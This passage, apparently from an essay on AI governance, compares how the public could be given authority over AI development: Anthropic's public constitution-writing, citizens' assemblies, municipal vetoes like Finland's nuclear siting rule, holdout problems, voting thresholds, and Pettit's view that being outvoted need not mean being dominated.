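In 2023 Anthropic invited members of the public to help write principles for a model, then trained a model on them. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, notes that the public's version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more than the company's own. But this participation was limited, because Anthropic chose the question and could have ignored the answer. Abiri argues that public institutions, not private ones, should hold the authority to govern AI.

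A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery, could include people from countries without AI developers. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change. Indonesia would get three or four of 100 seats based on its share of the world's population. But no government had to follow the assembly's advice, and an AI developer would be equally free to ignore a similar body.

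A veto would be harder to ignore. In Finland, the national government can't approve a nuclear plant or a nuclear waste store unless the municipality that would host it agrees. Such a veto can change how the gains are divided as well as the balance of power, because it improves people's position if no deal is reached.

The Finnish system works partly because a council decides for the whole municipality. Suppose instead that the project in the worked case affected 100 people and each of them had a veto. The project would yield 5,000, and 99 people have agreed to accept 30 each if it goes ahead. The developer would have 2,030 left but still needs the last person's consent. She would accept anything above 10, so an equal split of the remaining gain would pay her 1,020. That is 34 times what her neighbours would get for bearing the same risk, so everyone would want to sign last.

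She would also have power over the other 99, including anyone waiting for a cure the project might produce. If she used that power to get rich, a domination theorist could accuse her of exploiting them. The old Polish parliament let any single member block its decisions, and foreign governments bribed members to do it.

Majority voting removes the holdout's power, but it lets a majority impose a risk on the rest. Suppose 60 of the 100 value the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, as before, while the other 40 value it as a loss of 4,000, so their expected loss is 40. If the developer offers everyone 30, those in the majority gain 20 each, those in the minority lose 10 each, and the project passes. If the project needed approval from 80 people, the developer would have to offer everyone more than 40. At 42, the minority would gain 2 each, the majority would gain 32 each, and the developer would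 still make 8 per person.

A higher threshold can therefore protect a large minority without giving any one person control. But it can't help someone who would refuse the risk at any price and is outnumbered by people who wouldn't. It also lets a smaller minority block a project that would save other people's lives.

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that people can be outvoted without being dominated. If they share equally in controlling the government, they can regard a decision that goes against them as bad luck rather than a sign that someone else is their master. This is plausible enough for someone who loses a vote about a new road and may win the next vote, but less so for people who lose every vote about AI. If the risk they voted against kills everyone, they will also have no chance to reverse the decision.
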